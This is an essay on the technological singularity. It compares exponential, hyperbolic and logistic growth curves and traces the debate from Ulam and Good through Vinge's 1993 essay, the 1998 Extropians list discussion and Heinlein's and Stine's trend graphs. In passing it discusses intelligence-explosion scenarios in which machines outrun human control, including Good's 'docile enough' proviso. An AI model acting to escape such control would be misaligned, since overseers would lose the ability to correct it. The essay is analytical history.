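# Is the technological singularity a feature of a graph or a real discontinuity in human progress?

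## The word singularity and the three growth curves behind it

The technological singularity is a supposed event or period in which technology, above all machine intelligence, transforms human life so fast or so thoroughly that people before it cannot foresee what comes after. Many arguments for it extend a growth curve for population, economic output, computing power or, most recently, the abilities of AI systems. Critics say the singularity results from how someone drew or fitted the curve. Some defenders answer that the argument has always rested on what would follow once a greater-than-human intelligence exists, and not on a curve.

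### What the word means in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down. Often the function goes to infinity there, as the reference site Mathwords explains under *Singularity*. A simple example is 1/x, which equals 10 at x = 0.1 and 1,000 at x = 0.001, but has no value at x = 0 because division by zero is undefined.

Mathematicians call this kind of point a pole, which in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pole (of a function)* means that the size of the function increases without bound as x gets closer. The dates at which growth formulas become infinite are poles. At an essential singularity, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Essential singular point*, the function has no limit, finite or infinite. For example, e^(1/x) increases without bound as x approaches zero from the positive side, but shrinks towards zero as x approaches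 from the negative side.

In physics, a spacetime singularity is a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009). The familiar example is the centre of a black hole, where matter has infinite density and zero volume in the textbook picture given by Lumen Learning's *Black Holes*. Physicists disagree about how literally to take this prediction. An earlier edition of the encyclopedia entry reports that many eminent physicists take it as a sign that general relativity's description fails at that point, while others hope to find new physics there.

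A black hole's event horizon is the boundary from behind which no light or other signal can escape, so it limits what people outside can know. The horizon is not itself a singularity. Density does not become infinite there, and a traveller falling through would measure nothing special at the moment of crossing.

Talk of a technological singularity draws on two ideas, a quantity that becomes infinite and a horizon beyond which the future can't be foreseen. One can occur without the other. A growth formula can reach infinity on a date that anyone can calculate in advance, and the future can be impossible to foresee even if no quantity becomes infinite.

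### Exponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per period. A quantity that grows by 10% a period doubles about every 7.3 periods, whatever its size, and is finite at every date. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. Logistic growth follows an S-curve, which starts out nearly exponential and then flattens towards a ceiling.

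In the table, all three curves start at 100 and grow by roughly 10% in the first period. The exponential column grows by 10% every period. The logistic column starts at the same growth rate but has a ceiling of 10,000. The hyperbolic column is 1,000 divided by the number of periods left until period 10.

| Period | Logistic | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 111 |
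| 2 | 121 | 121 | 125 |
| 3 | 133 | 133 | 143 |
| 5 | 160 | 161 | 200 |
| 8 | 212 | 214 | 500 |
| 9 | 233 | 236 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 255 | 259 | infinite |
| 30 | 1,498 | 1,745 | – |
| 50 | 5,425 | 11,739 | – |
| 100 | 9,929 | 1,378,061 | – |

For the first two or three periods, the columns are so close that a forecaster with slightly noisy measurements could not tell which process produced the data. The logistic and exponential columns stay within 2% of each other through period 10, so a reader who saw only those periods could not tell that one of them has a ceiling.

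The hyperbolic column gets to infinity by squeezing its doublings together. It goes from 100 to 200 in five periods, from 200 to 400 in two and a half, from 400 to 800 in one and a quarter. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the endless sum 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + ... comes to exactly 10. So infinitely many doublings fit in before period 10, which is what makes that date a finite-time singularity. (Past it the formula gives negative numbers, which mean nothing for a population or an economy.)

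On an ordinary plot, where equal distances stand for equal amounts, all three curves bend upwards at first. The exponential curve keeps getting steeper but never becomes vertical. The hyperbolic curve rises without limit as it approaches period 10. The logistic curve steepens until about period 48, when it is halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off.

A log plot makes the three curves much easier to tell apart. Equal distances on its vertical axis represent equal ratios, so the step from 100 to 1,000 is as tall as the step from 1,000 to 10,000. Exponential growth becomes a straight line, which here rises tenfold about every 24 periods. Logistic growth follows nearly the same line at first, then levels off. Hyperbolic growth bends upwards even on this scale. Its first tenfold rise takes 9 periods, the next takes 0.9, and the one after that takes 0.09.

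A log-log plot has logarithmic scales on both axes. A hyperbolic curve can appear as a straight line on it if the horizontal axis shows the time remaining until the date when the curve reaches infinity, so that date has to be chosen before the graph is drawn. For example, if the value is 100 with ten periods left, 1,000 with one left, and 10,000 with a tenth of a period left, the points lie on a straight line.

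Much of the critics' case depends on the difference between exponential and hyperbolic growth. The computer scientist Ed Felten, a self-described sceptic, explained it in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Computing capacity had doubled about every 18 months for some fifty years, following the rule of thumb known as Moore's law. Felten found this speed remarkable, but it was still ordinary exponential growth, and a literal singularity would need the doubling time to keep shrinking until it reached zero. He knew of no theoretical reason to expect that, and added that virtually nothing in nature or human life grows faster than exponentially.

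The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed the last claim in the comments. He wrote that world population once grew at 0.001% a year, then 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. At those rates, the doubling time fell from about 70,000 years to about 70. Christiano agreed that such an acceleration must end, because technology and resources have limits. But he thought most people would count growth far above today's rates as a singularity, even if it never became infinite.

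If Christiano's figures are even roughly right, Felten was wrong that faster-than-exponential growth hardly occurs, though right that nobody should expect it to reach infinity. Another commenter, Michael Morehouse, objected that the section on exponentials was a digression, since neither I. J. Good nor Vernor Vinge seemed to have made exponential growth part of the definition. Morehouse is right about Good's text, at least.

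### How the word came into use

The earliest known use of the term is second-hand. It comes from *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam's (1958) long memoir of his friend, a leading twentieth-century mathematician and pioneer of computing. In one sentence, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it brings to human life. He wrote that these made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

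The wording is Ulam's, so nobody can say how much of it was von Neumann's. The sentence includes no curve, date, or machine more intelligent than a person. Both men were mathematicians and knew the technical meaning of "essential singularity". Taken strictly, the term would suggest a point where the old pattern settles to no value at all, which fits the idea of familiar life breaking off better than growth to infinity does. But one adjective in a recollection is weak evidence for that reading.

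A page later, Ulam wrote that von Neumann's huge knowledge of ancient history shaped his views of the future through "a sort of analytic continuation", another term from the same branch of mathematics. Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it is already known, and a singularity is a point the extension cannot pass through. Von Neumann's record as a forecaster was mixed. Ulam wrote that most of his forecasts of the Second World War and the events leading to it were amazingly accurate. After 1945, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely to come almost at once, but it did not.

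The British statistician Good brought superhuman machines into the discussion with his paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

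Good reached this conclusion without fitting a trend. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had said on television that building a machine with merely human intelligence would be pointless, since there is already an easier way to make human brains. Good granted that it would be uneconomical, but thought it fairly probable that whoever could build one could build an ultraintelligent one at double the cost. His argument gives a reason why each machine could design a better successor, but not why the successors should come faster and faster or why the improvements should not get smaller. The premises therefore do not support the speed that "explosion" implies.

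Vinge, a science fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 magazine piece and then in the 1993 essay that made it widely known. The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought it to a mass audience in 2005 with *The Singularity Is Near*, which is full of exponential charts. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, Bostrom (2005) observed that von Neumann's version concerned technological change in general leading to some kind of discontinuity, while people now often meant a narrower prediction, that self-improving AI would bring radical change within a very short time.

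The philosopher David Chalmers later sorted the uses of the word by strength in *The Singularity* (2010). In the loose sense, ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. The core sense, which he adopted, is Good's intelligence explosion. Speed and intelligence go to infinity only in a very strict sense, and he gave an example of how that could happen in theory.

Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves AI systems running on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on. These intervals add up to four years, by which point computing speed would be infinite. Chalmers credited this argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, writing in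 1985, and quoted a short 1996 version by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The arithmetic is the same as in the hyperbolic column above, because doubling at a constant pace in the designers' time is hyperbolic growth in calendar time. Chalmers did not believe speed would become infinite, because physical law would stop the process first. He thought the limits of physics might still lie far beyond human capacity, and that the process could approach them in a relatively short time.

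### The Extropians

Chalmers also remarked that academic philosophers and AI researchers had mostly ignored the subject, and that the discussion had taken place in popular books, workshops and internet forums. In the 1990s much of it took place among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to push human beings past their biological limits. Their leading figure, the British-born philosopher Max More, defined extropy in *The Extropian Principles* (1998) as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. An Extropian was anyone who sought to increase it. The Observer (1995) described a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California.

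The group began with the magazine *Extropy*. More and a friend who wrote as T. O. Morrow printed 50 copies of the first issue in 1988, according to the essay *The Extropian Creed*. The e-mail list followed in 1991. The Extropy Institute, which they founded around the magazine, described the list in an information sheet as its most popular service. Bostrom, who knew the group, thought the list was perhaps more important than the Institute's conferences. It brought together people who had been working separately on life extension, nanotechnology, space and machine intelligence. It also attracted some who liked the ideas but were not joiners, including the economist Robin Hanson and the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg. Bostrom called the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were well ahead of anything in print. In *A Double Feature on The Extropians*, Tabarrok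 (2023) went back through the archive and was repeatedly surprised by how much of the present argument about AI and existential risk was already there in 1996.

An open list allows discussion of speculative subjects that journals will not publish, but it does not keep people on topic. Hanson complained that the thousands of conversations about the singularity ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one part of it critically. In 1998 he organised a critical examination, which became *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. He invited 34 people to comment, including Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge answered them. Then, from 6 to 20 September, Vinge, the commentators and anyone else who wanted to join debated the subject on the Extropians list.

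## Vinge's claim about superhuman intelligence, and what would count as a discontinuity

In 1998, Hanson organised a debate about *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In that essay, Vinge told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after that. He used a growth curve for only one part of his argument.

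### The argument of 1993

Vinge did not number his steps. They come out roughly like this:

1. Technology can produce minds greater than human. Vinge listed four routes: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect.
2. Once such minds drive progress, it will go much faster than it does with people in charge.
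3. Part of that progress will be the creation of still greater minds, in less and less time.
4. The resulting world will differ from the human past as radically as human life differs from that of the lower animals.
5. So at that point people's old models of the future fail. Vinge called this point the singularity.

Vinge's argument relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. Natural selection tests a new design by whether the animals that have it live or die. People can run the test in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that run such simulations even faster to bring another change of the same size.

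The curve comes in when he puts a date on the event. Three of the four routes depend largely on better computer hardware, which had improved along what he called an "amazingly steady curve". Based largely on this trend, he said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave calendar years because AI enthusiasts, as an acquaintance had pointed out to him, had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years. (The thirty years in his own abstract ran out in 2023, but the window is still open.)

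A hardware trend can predict a date only if we also know how much hardware is enough. Vinge reported disagreement about this at a 1992 workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines. Most participants expected hardware to match the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032, which is close to Vinge's own window. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another thought single neurons might compute far more than people supposed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every 18 months, the first gap takes about 15 years to close and the second about 50. The same trend could therefore put the crossing in 2007 or 2042, depending on how much a single neuron computes, which nobody knew.

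Even then, hardware was only a precondition. Vinge expected many false starts in developing the software, so self-aware machines would probably come only after computers had become substantially more powerful than brains. He also thought the hardware curve might level off in the early 2000s if the most pessimistic estimate of the brain's computing power was right, because people would be unable to automate the design work that further improvement required. The result would be some very powerful computers and a kind of golden age, but no further progress.

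Defenders who deny that Vinge's argument rested on a curve are therefore right about his case for a break, but his date for it did rest on one. The date is a large part of what made his claim startling. On the Extropians list, Hanson observed that most thoughtful people would accept superhuman machines, and a world hard to imagine now, if technology had another billion years to develop. Vinge used the hardware curve to predict the machines within decades, and the analogy with evolution to predict the transformed world within a few years of that.

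### What Vinge kept in 1998

When Vinge answered Hanson's commentators, he reduced his position to two points. He thought superhuman intelligence could plausibly be created if technical progress continued for another few years, and that its existence would yield forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Neither point involves an infinite quantity or any particular speed.

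Vinge told three of the commentators separately that he had never meant that anything would become infinite, and he agreed that the suggestion of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He told Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the event "the Spike", that he liked the word because it suggested a place where a smooth, simple model fails and people need a more complicated description.

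He also sketched a future in which hardware keeps improving and no superhuman mind ever appears. In "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Software gains three units of effectiveness when hardware becomes a thousand times better, and six when it becomes a million times better. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in what computers can do. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and admitted that he hadn't defined "effectiveness", but he took the general possibility seriously. When he ranked the outcomes on 15 September 1998, he put a very sudden takeoff first and a future with no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software, second.

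One of the commentators, the philosopher Nick Bostrom, objected that people were using "singularity" for at least three different things. These were verticality (extremely fast technological change), superintelligence (the creation of minds greater than human) and unpredictability (a point beyond which nobody could know what would happen). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but Bostrom could not tell which of them belonged to the definition. If superhuman minds arrived and progress became extremely fast, but people had foreseen the results quite well, it would be unclear whether Vinge had misdescribed the singularity or there had been no singularity. Bostrom thought this question was purely verbal, but worth settling so that people did not talk past one another.

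In his reply, Vinge treated Superintelligence as the core claim, called Verticality "just a plausible side effect", and kept Unpredictability in the milder form of his second point. He and Bostrom also agreed that mature nanotechnology, which would build objects molecule by molecule, might make progress very fast by present standards without any superhuman mind. Neither thought that would amount to a singularity, since people would still have to design everything the machines could make.

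Yudkowsky made a similar division nine years later on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI (2007). He described three schools:

- **Accelerating Change.** Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version, change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and forecasters can use them to date future technologies.
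- **Event Horizon.** Technology will soon produce minds smarter than any human, and a person would need to be at least as smart to predict what they will do.
- **Intelligence Explosion.** Minds that can improve intelligence will use the gains to improve it further, in a positive feedback loop.

The summary on LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, links the schools to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. In their strongest forms, the schools contradict one another. Nobody can forecast the later part of this century by extending a smooth curve if minds beyond human prediction will be shaping it, and a runaway feedback loop would make progress faster than the old curve.

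Vinge fits his assigned school only loosely. A commenter on *FAI FAQ draft* noticed that he never mentioned black holes or event horizons in the 1993 essay, although in 1998 he accepted "prediction horizon" as part of what he had wanted to convey. The essay also opens with accelerating progress and quotes Good on the intelligence explosion, so it contains ideas from all three schools.

### Four kinds of discontinuity

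Bostrom's Verticality is still too broad, because "extremely fast" could describe a sudden leap, a new and faster steady pace, or a formula approaching infinity. Adding a failure of prediction to these three gives four separate things that people might mean by a discontinuity in human progress.

| Kind | What happens | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in level | A quantity leaps far above its trend, and may then grow at its old pace | World output doubles in one year, then goes back to growing 3% a year |
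| Change in growth rate | A quantity starts doubling on a new, shorter schedule | World output doubles in one year, and again in each of the following years |
| Finite-time singularity | A formula reaches infinity on a definite date | Doublings that take ten years, then five, then two and a half, closing in on a date; nobody could measure the infinity itself |
| Limit to prediction | People can no longer foresee what comes next | Forecasters who used to beat chance on certain questions stop doing so when the event arrives |

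A jump in level and a change in growth rate produce identical records after one year and can be told apart only from later data. Hanson relied on this distinction when he objected that a single gain in thinking speed should raise output once, without permanently raising its growth rate.

Steps that keep getting shorter produce a finite-time singularity only if their total length is finite. Vinge wrote that superhuman minds would create their successors on ever shorter time scales, and called the result "an exponential runaway". Suppose the first generation takes a year, the next half a year, the next a third, the next a quarter, and so on. The total time grows without limit, so there is no date by which infinitely many generations have passed. The number of generations still grows roughly exponentially, so Vinge's word "exponential" could be right. The designers in Chalmers's example reach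 a pole only because each interval is half as long as the last. Vinge never said how quickly the intervals would shrink, so his argument does not imply a pole.

A limit on what forecasters can predict need not appear in any economic series. During the list debate, Damien Sullivan, another commentator, gave the example of people dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities", a future that no science fiction writer could set a story in, while an economist noticed only a modest rise in national output. Testing for such a limit requires forecasts recorded before the event. Because forecasts normally get worse the further ahead they reach, a sharp limit would show up as a sudden drop in accuracy at the event, beyond the usual decline.

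The arrival of superhuman intelligence is not itself any of the four. A machine whose test scores rise by five points a year will pass the best human score in some particular year without any unusual change in its chart. Vinge's break would come afterwards, once the machine can do work that no person can. He suggested some signs that it was getting close. One was lasting technological unemployment, rather than jobs moving to new industries. Another was that the best research groups would no longer run short of scientists and engineers. A third was that the most powerful computer systems would become less like engineered software and more like animals, whose behaviour their makers could not fully determine. Today's large neural networks fit that last description fairly well, since engineers train them on data without writing out the rules. All of these signs would be evidence about the cause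 of a break, and researchers would still have to check whether output, growth or forecasts had broken with the past.

### Whether the future is a wall or a fog

In the 1993 essay, Vinge described science fiction writers who felt "an opaque wall across the future". Elsewhere he made the stronger claim that things beyond the singularity were completely unknowable, and he compared people trying to understand superhuman minds to goldfish trying to understand people. In 1998 he remarked that critics used to doubt that machines could equal the human mind, but that the group he was discussing mostly objected to the claim of unknowability.

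Hanson thought the goldfish comparison failed. Goldfish do not understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language and can reason about minds quite unlike their own. Groups of people also already understand things and manage systems that are too complex for any one member. He expected that people could develop the concepts needed to understand new minds, or at least follow them when somebody explained them. He thought our view of the future "fades into a fog of possibilities, as usual", rather than ending at a sharp horizon. He also complained that the word "unknowable" had become a mental block, and that Vinge's admirers were rebuking people who tried to analyse what came next.

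Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against this. His intuition still leaned towards the strong claim, but he had come to find Hanson's view more plausible over the years. A superhuman creature might be conscious of little more than a person is, and owe its ability to extraordinarily good intuition supported by a vast amount of unconscious processing. People could partly imagine that, because much of their own thinking is unconscious.

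Even the animal comparison leaves room for prediction. In the list posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney asked what insects get right about people. Butterflies avoid large animals, some of which would try to catch them, and lice and cockroaches have long thrived by living close to humans. Their model of a human being is very crude, but it works for the few things that matter to them. People might likewise know a few useful things about superhuman minds while missing nearly everything else about them. This limits the strong claim but isn't very comforting, because a model that is generally useful can still miss a serious danger, as a cockroach's model of people can miss pest control.

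Bostrom went further. He pointed out that unpredictability is a very strong claim, because it means that people cannot know anything about the later world, not only that they don't yet. He thought they could already predict some of it. A superintelligence would probably colonise space in a sphere expanding at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If many independent agents were competing, forecasters could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behaviour. And since people would create the first superintelligence, it would share its creators' values unless they made a serious mistake. The world would then tend towards whatever arrangement of matter best served those values, so a forecaster could begin by asking which values the creators were likely to hold.

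The argument assumes that the creators will instill the values they intend. If they make a mistake, which Bostrom acknowledged was possible, a forecaster who knows what they wanted will know little about what they will get. He added that even a correct guess about the values might not help much, since it could be very hard to work out which physical structure would serve them best.

The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen asked what "unpredictable" meant. Most prediction means giving some outcomes higher odds than others. Nobody could be certain who would win the 1996 American presidential election, but a well-informed observer could give Clinton a very high probability of beating Dole. A future would be strictly unpredictable only if there were no reason to favour any outcome over another. Nielsen found that idea ridiculous, because some outcomes are impossible for any mind to bring about.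 Special relativity very probably rules out signalling faster than light. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s. So people can discover limits on future technologies without knowing what those technologies will be.

Vinge granted that these were good examples of unattainable goals. But they don't help predict what a future society would be like, as Nielsen more or less acknowledged. Nielsen was not sure that anyone could say much about future social, political or economic institutions, and pointed out that such forecasts are hard enough within existing societies. We can know that superhuman machines can't send messages faster than light without knowing whether there will still be governments or people.

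"Fog" seems to me too mild a word for that, but "wall" is clearly too strong, because everyone in the exchange, including Vinge, ended up accepting that we can know something about the later world.

Some writers have nevertheless kept unpredictability in the definition. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* does so, and responds to Bostrom's objection that if nothing can be known, nobody has a reason to try to influence the outcome. It argues that people can reasonably expect profound changes without knowing what they will be, and so have good reason to act early. This establishes urgency but not what to do, because choosing one action over another requires at least some belief about where each will lead. Bostrom's objection therefore still applies to anyone who holds the strong claim and also recommends a policy.

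Michael Lorrey, a member of the list, objected that the singularity was only the horizon of a person's vision, which would recede as people advanced, so nobody would ever reach it. Vinge partly agreed. He wrote on 19 September that someone who became greater than human would properly regard the event as a horizon. But he kept the word "singularity" for two reasons. First, people had got past earlier technological horizons with the ordinary flexibility of the human mind, whereas he thought the coming change would probably be as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. Second, "horizon" suggests that the same traveller is there before and after. An embryo becomes a child, and the child in some sense includes the embryo, but he didn't think anyone would describe this change as the embryo moving past its horizon.

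This makes the limit to prediction depend on the observer. The same event could be a sharp break for people who stay as they are but a series of manageable steps for those who change along with it.

### More's Surge

Max More did not expect a discontinuity even if superhuman minds arrived. He had no doubt that machines would one day reach human-level intelligence, but he did not see why they should then leap far beyond it. He noted that humans already have human-level intelligence, yet human cognitive scientists have not yet made themselves smarter. Running such a mind faster would not necessarily help, and Vinge himself had written that a dog's mind would gain little insight from a thousand years of thinking at high speed. More accepted that millions of fast minds working together would bring impressively swift improvements, but he would not call this a radical discontinuity.

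More forecast "a Surge, not a Singularity". His main argument was that even if superintelligence appeared suddenly, its effects on the world would be continuous. A superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, and it would have to run experiments and wait for the results. He wrote that businesses had used computers for decades before gains in productivity became apparent, because the gains came only once companies had reorganised their work around the machines.

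To see how strong this brake could be, suppose a new medicine takes ten years to develop, four for thinking and six for trials and construction. Even infinitely fast thinkers would still need six years, so the project's speed would less than double. To speed it up more, the new minds would have to shorten the trials and construction or find ways to do without them. More allowed for this by making an exception for a world that already had full nanotechnology and robotics.

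Of the four kinds, More rejected a jump in level and a finite-time singularity. He did not reject a change in growth rate, because he expected progress to accelerate by more than people were used to. A large enough Surge would therefore count as a discontinuity in one ordinary sense of the word. How abrupt it looked would also depend on the time scale. He thought enormous improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries. A century of such change would look abrupt on a chart of the last hundred thousand years but gradual to anyone living through it.

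Vinge replied that he still expected a very fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. Answering Anders Sandberg, who had written about how new technology spreads, he suggested that the next generation of infrastructure would be so superior and so easy to install that people would adopt it even where they had invested heavily in the old kind. This addresses More's point about slow institutions, but it was a guess about technologies that did not exist, while More could cite what had happened with computers.

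Hanson questioned Vinge's evidence about speed, and took him to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. If progress means economic growth, history fits this badly. Growth sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, while brains ran at the same speed. In the twentieth century computers became vastly faster, but growth did not accelerate much. Finney answered that computers might matter only past a threshold, and that in 1998 their total power was still too small to make a difference. The record up to then gave Vinge's claim no support, though Hanson's figures could not rule out such a threshold.

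On 16 September Vinge sent the list his two points again, and Hanson gave up. He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean by "singularity" only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". In Hanson's view, Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. The complaint is fair about the speed, because Vinge had supported it with the same evolutionary analogy in 1993 and 1998 without adding an estimate. It is less fair about the definition, since Vinge had already written in 1993 that superhumanity was "the essence of the Singularity".

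## The growth curves Extropians drew, and whether they misstate the argument

The Extropians knew of several graphs on which some quantity became infinite, although Vinge never meant that anything would. The oldest came from science fiction magazines of the 1950s and 1960s, before the Extropian movement existed. Damien Broderick, who called the singularity "the Spike", helped bring these graphs into the discussion. His book *The Spike* cited a 1961 article by the rocket engineer G. Harry Stine, and in a later journal article Broderick (2012) traced the idea to a 1952 graph by the novelist Robert Heinlein.

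### Heinlein's four lines

Heinlein wrote his essay for *Cosmopolitan* in 1949 and 1950. The magazine rejected it, according to the Heinlein Archive, and it came out as "Where To?" in *Galaxy Science Fiction* (1952). The solid line on his graph, "the curve of human achievement", stood for many things at once, including the use of power, the speed of transport, the number of scientists and technicians, and the growth of knowledge. He then drew four dotted lines into the future:

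1. Progress stops. Heinlein compared people who expect this to a patent official who resigned because everything had already been invented.
2. Progress slows down as it reaches diminishing returns.
3. Progress continues at its present rate, in a straight line. Heinlein thought only very daring people would go this far.
4. Progress keeps getting steeper, indefinitely.

He chose the fourth line because he saw no mathematical, scientific or historical reason to expect any of the others. But he gave no reason to expect the curve to keep steepening, and the lack of a reason to expect it to flatten is not enough to show that it will.

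The graph has no numbers on it, as a Black Gate review points out, and nobody could say what units would combine mathematics with miles travelled. The essay's one figure is Heinlein's forecast that the changes of the next fifty years would be at least eight times as great as those of the last fifty. Ordinary exponential growth with a doubling time of about 17 years would meet that minimum, so the minimum doesn't imply a date at which anything becomes infinite. For example, a quantity that stands at 1 in 1900 reaches 8 in 1950 and 64 in 2000, so it gains 7 in the first half-century and 56 in the second.

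The blog post *We'll largely skip over the author's fixation on casual nudity* (2018) criticises the graph for starting in 1900, at the end of a huge burst of science and invention. Starting two decades earlier would have spoiled the curve. It is also hard to argue that progress sped up steadily from decade to decade between 1900 and the 1930s. The post suggests that the curve looked right in the 1950s because several technologies were on the steep part of their S-curves at once, which made progress feel exponential.

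Heinlein's steepest line did not involve superhuman minds. He predicted that by 2000 people would have explored the solar system and begun building a starship, and that telephones would fit in a handbag. But he listed "manlike robots with manlike reactions" and any real understanding of what thought is among the things that would not come soon, if ever. He had also suggested a limit to prediction, without drawing a curve, in a 1946 letter that Broderick (2002) posted to the mailing list in *Heinlein (1946) on the Singularity*. Heinlein wrote that if there was no atomic war, technical progress would accelerate so much that only short-range predictions could be reasonably accurate.

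### Stine's speed curve

Stine built his main curve from the speeds of named devices. In *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*, an excerpt from his 1961 article, he began with a man running at 10 miles an hour in 30,000 BC. A rider reached 30 by about 2000 BC, a train 128 in 1905, and aeroplanes 500 in the late 1930s, followed by rockets. Each device's speed followed an S-curve, rising sharply and then levelling off at its practical limit. But a new device based on a new idea always took over, so the overall curve kept getting steeper.

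In Stine's figures, the doubling time for top speed falls from nearly 18,000 years between the runner and the rider to about 1,900 years between the rider and the train, and about 17 years between the train and the aeroplanes. Doubling times shrink like this in hyperbolic growth, and Stine correctly observed that his curve bent upwards even on a log plot. He said it still did when he also put time on a reversed logarithmic scale. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the shape depends on the date from which the time scale counts back. If that date is later than the pole, even a perfect hyperbola will bend upwards.

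The method had already succeeded once. According to Stine, officers at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research drew the speed curve in 1953 and used it to predict that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957. Sputnik did so that October. Stine extended the curve and concluded that people would travel at near-infinite speed by 1982. He admitted that he had no idea how, but inferred that a major scientific breakthrough must be coming, since something would have to keep the curve rising.

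This reverses cause and effect. Top speed had risen because people kept inventing faster vehicles. The curve recorded the results but could not guarantee another invention. The officers of 1953 already had rockets, and engineers knew roughly how to make them bigger, but the forecast for 1982 depended on a machine nobody had thought of.

Stine believed that all such trend curves became vertical before 2000. By 1981, one person would control as much energy as the sun produces, and anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents. By 1970, computers might have as many circuits as the human brain, a number he put at four billion. He asked whether such machines would think, but computers were only one of the six trends he listed, and he told his readers to assume that people would not let machines replace them.

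### Broderick's Spike

In *STINE* (1997), a post to the list that reproduced a passage from his book, Broderick called Stine's curves "totally bogus". He thought they were lines drawn through four or five largely unrelated histories. He wrote that athletes break records every year because they eat better and train more cleverly, but nobody will ever run a mile in a tenth of a second.

Broderick (1996) told the list in *Re: PREDICTION* that when he asked Stine about the predictions, Stine answered that science fiction was still too conservative. Broderick thought a plausible future might still resemble some of Stine's projections, given perhaps another 50 or 100 years.

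So Broderick rejected the curves but kept the Spike. This is harder to justify than he made it look, because the Spike is also a composite. In *That swell spike* (2001), he recalled that he thought of the image when he sketched several technological curves that stayed fairly flat for thousands of years and shot upwards in the last few centuries or decades. If we can't predict the next vehicle from a line through horses, trains and rockets, we can't predict the next technology from a line through several technologies either. We can expect the composite to continue only if something keeps supplying new S-curves as the old ones flatten. A mind better than ours at inventing things would do this, but then the forecast depends on that mind, and the curve adds little to it.

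Broderick wrote the 2001 post in reply to More, who expected "a powerful swell, rather than a sudden spike". Broderick thought the difference was a matter of perspective. He hoped the Spike would feel like a swell that people could surf as they lived through it, and expected it to look like a spike on any chart covering more than about a century. He did not know how much the "balkiness of the world" would delay each round of improvement. His view concedes a lot to critics who call the singularity a feature of a graph, because if the same events look like a swell on a short chart and a spike on a long one, the spike alone cannot show a discontinuity in progress.

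### Doubling every two subjective years

Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young contributor to the list, had a curve that did involve machine intelligence. Hanson quoted it on 18 September 1998, in the exchange that Finney and colleagues collected, and called it the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth.

Yudkowsky noted that human researchers double the speed of computers about every two years. At that pace, he expected computers to match the human brain around 2035. He then supposed that the computers take over the research. Each doubling would still take two years of the designers' own time, but half as much calendar time as the one before. Chalmers later quoted this series.

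| Doubling | Calendar time it takes | Years since the start | Speed compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 1 year | 3 | 4 |
| 3rd | 6 months | 3.5 | 8 |
| 4th | 3 months | 3.75 | 16 |
| 10th | 1.4 days | 3.996 | 1,024 |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 3.999996 | 1,048,576 |

The intervals add up to four years, and at the end of each doubling the speed equals 4 divided by the number of years left before that pole. Yudkowsky's designers move to the faster machines only after each doubling is complete. If they upgraded continuously, they would reach the pole after about 2.9 years.

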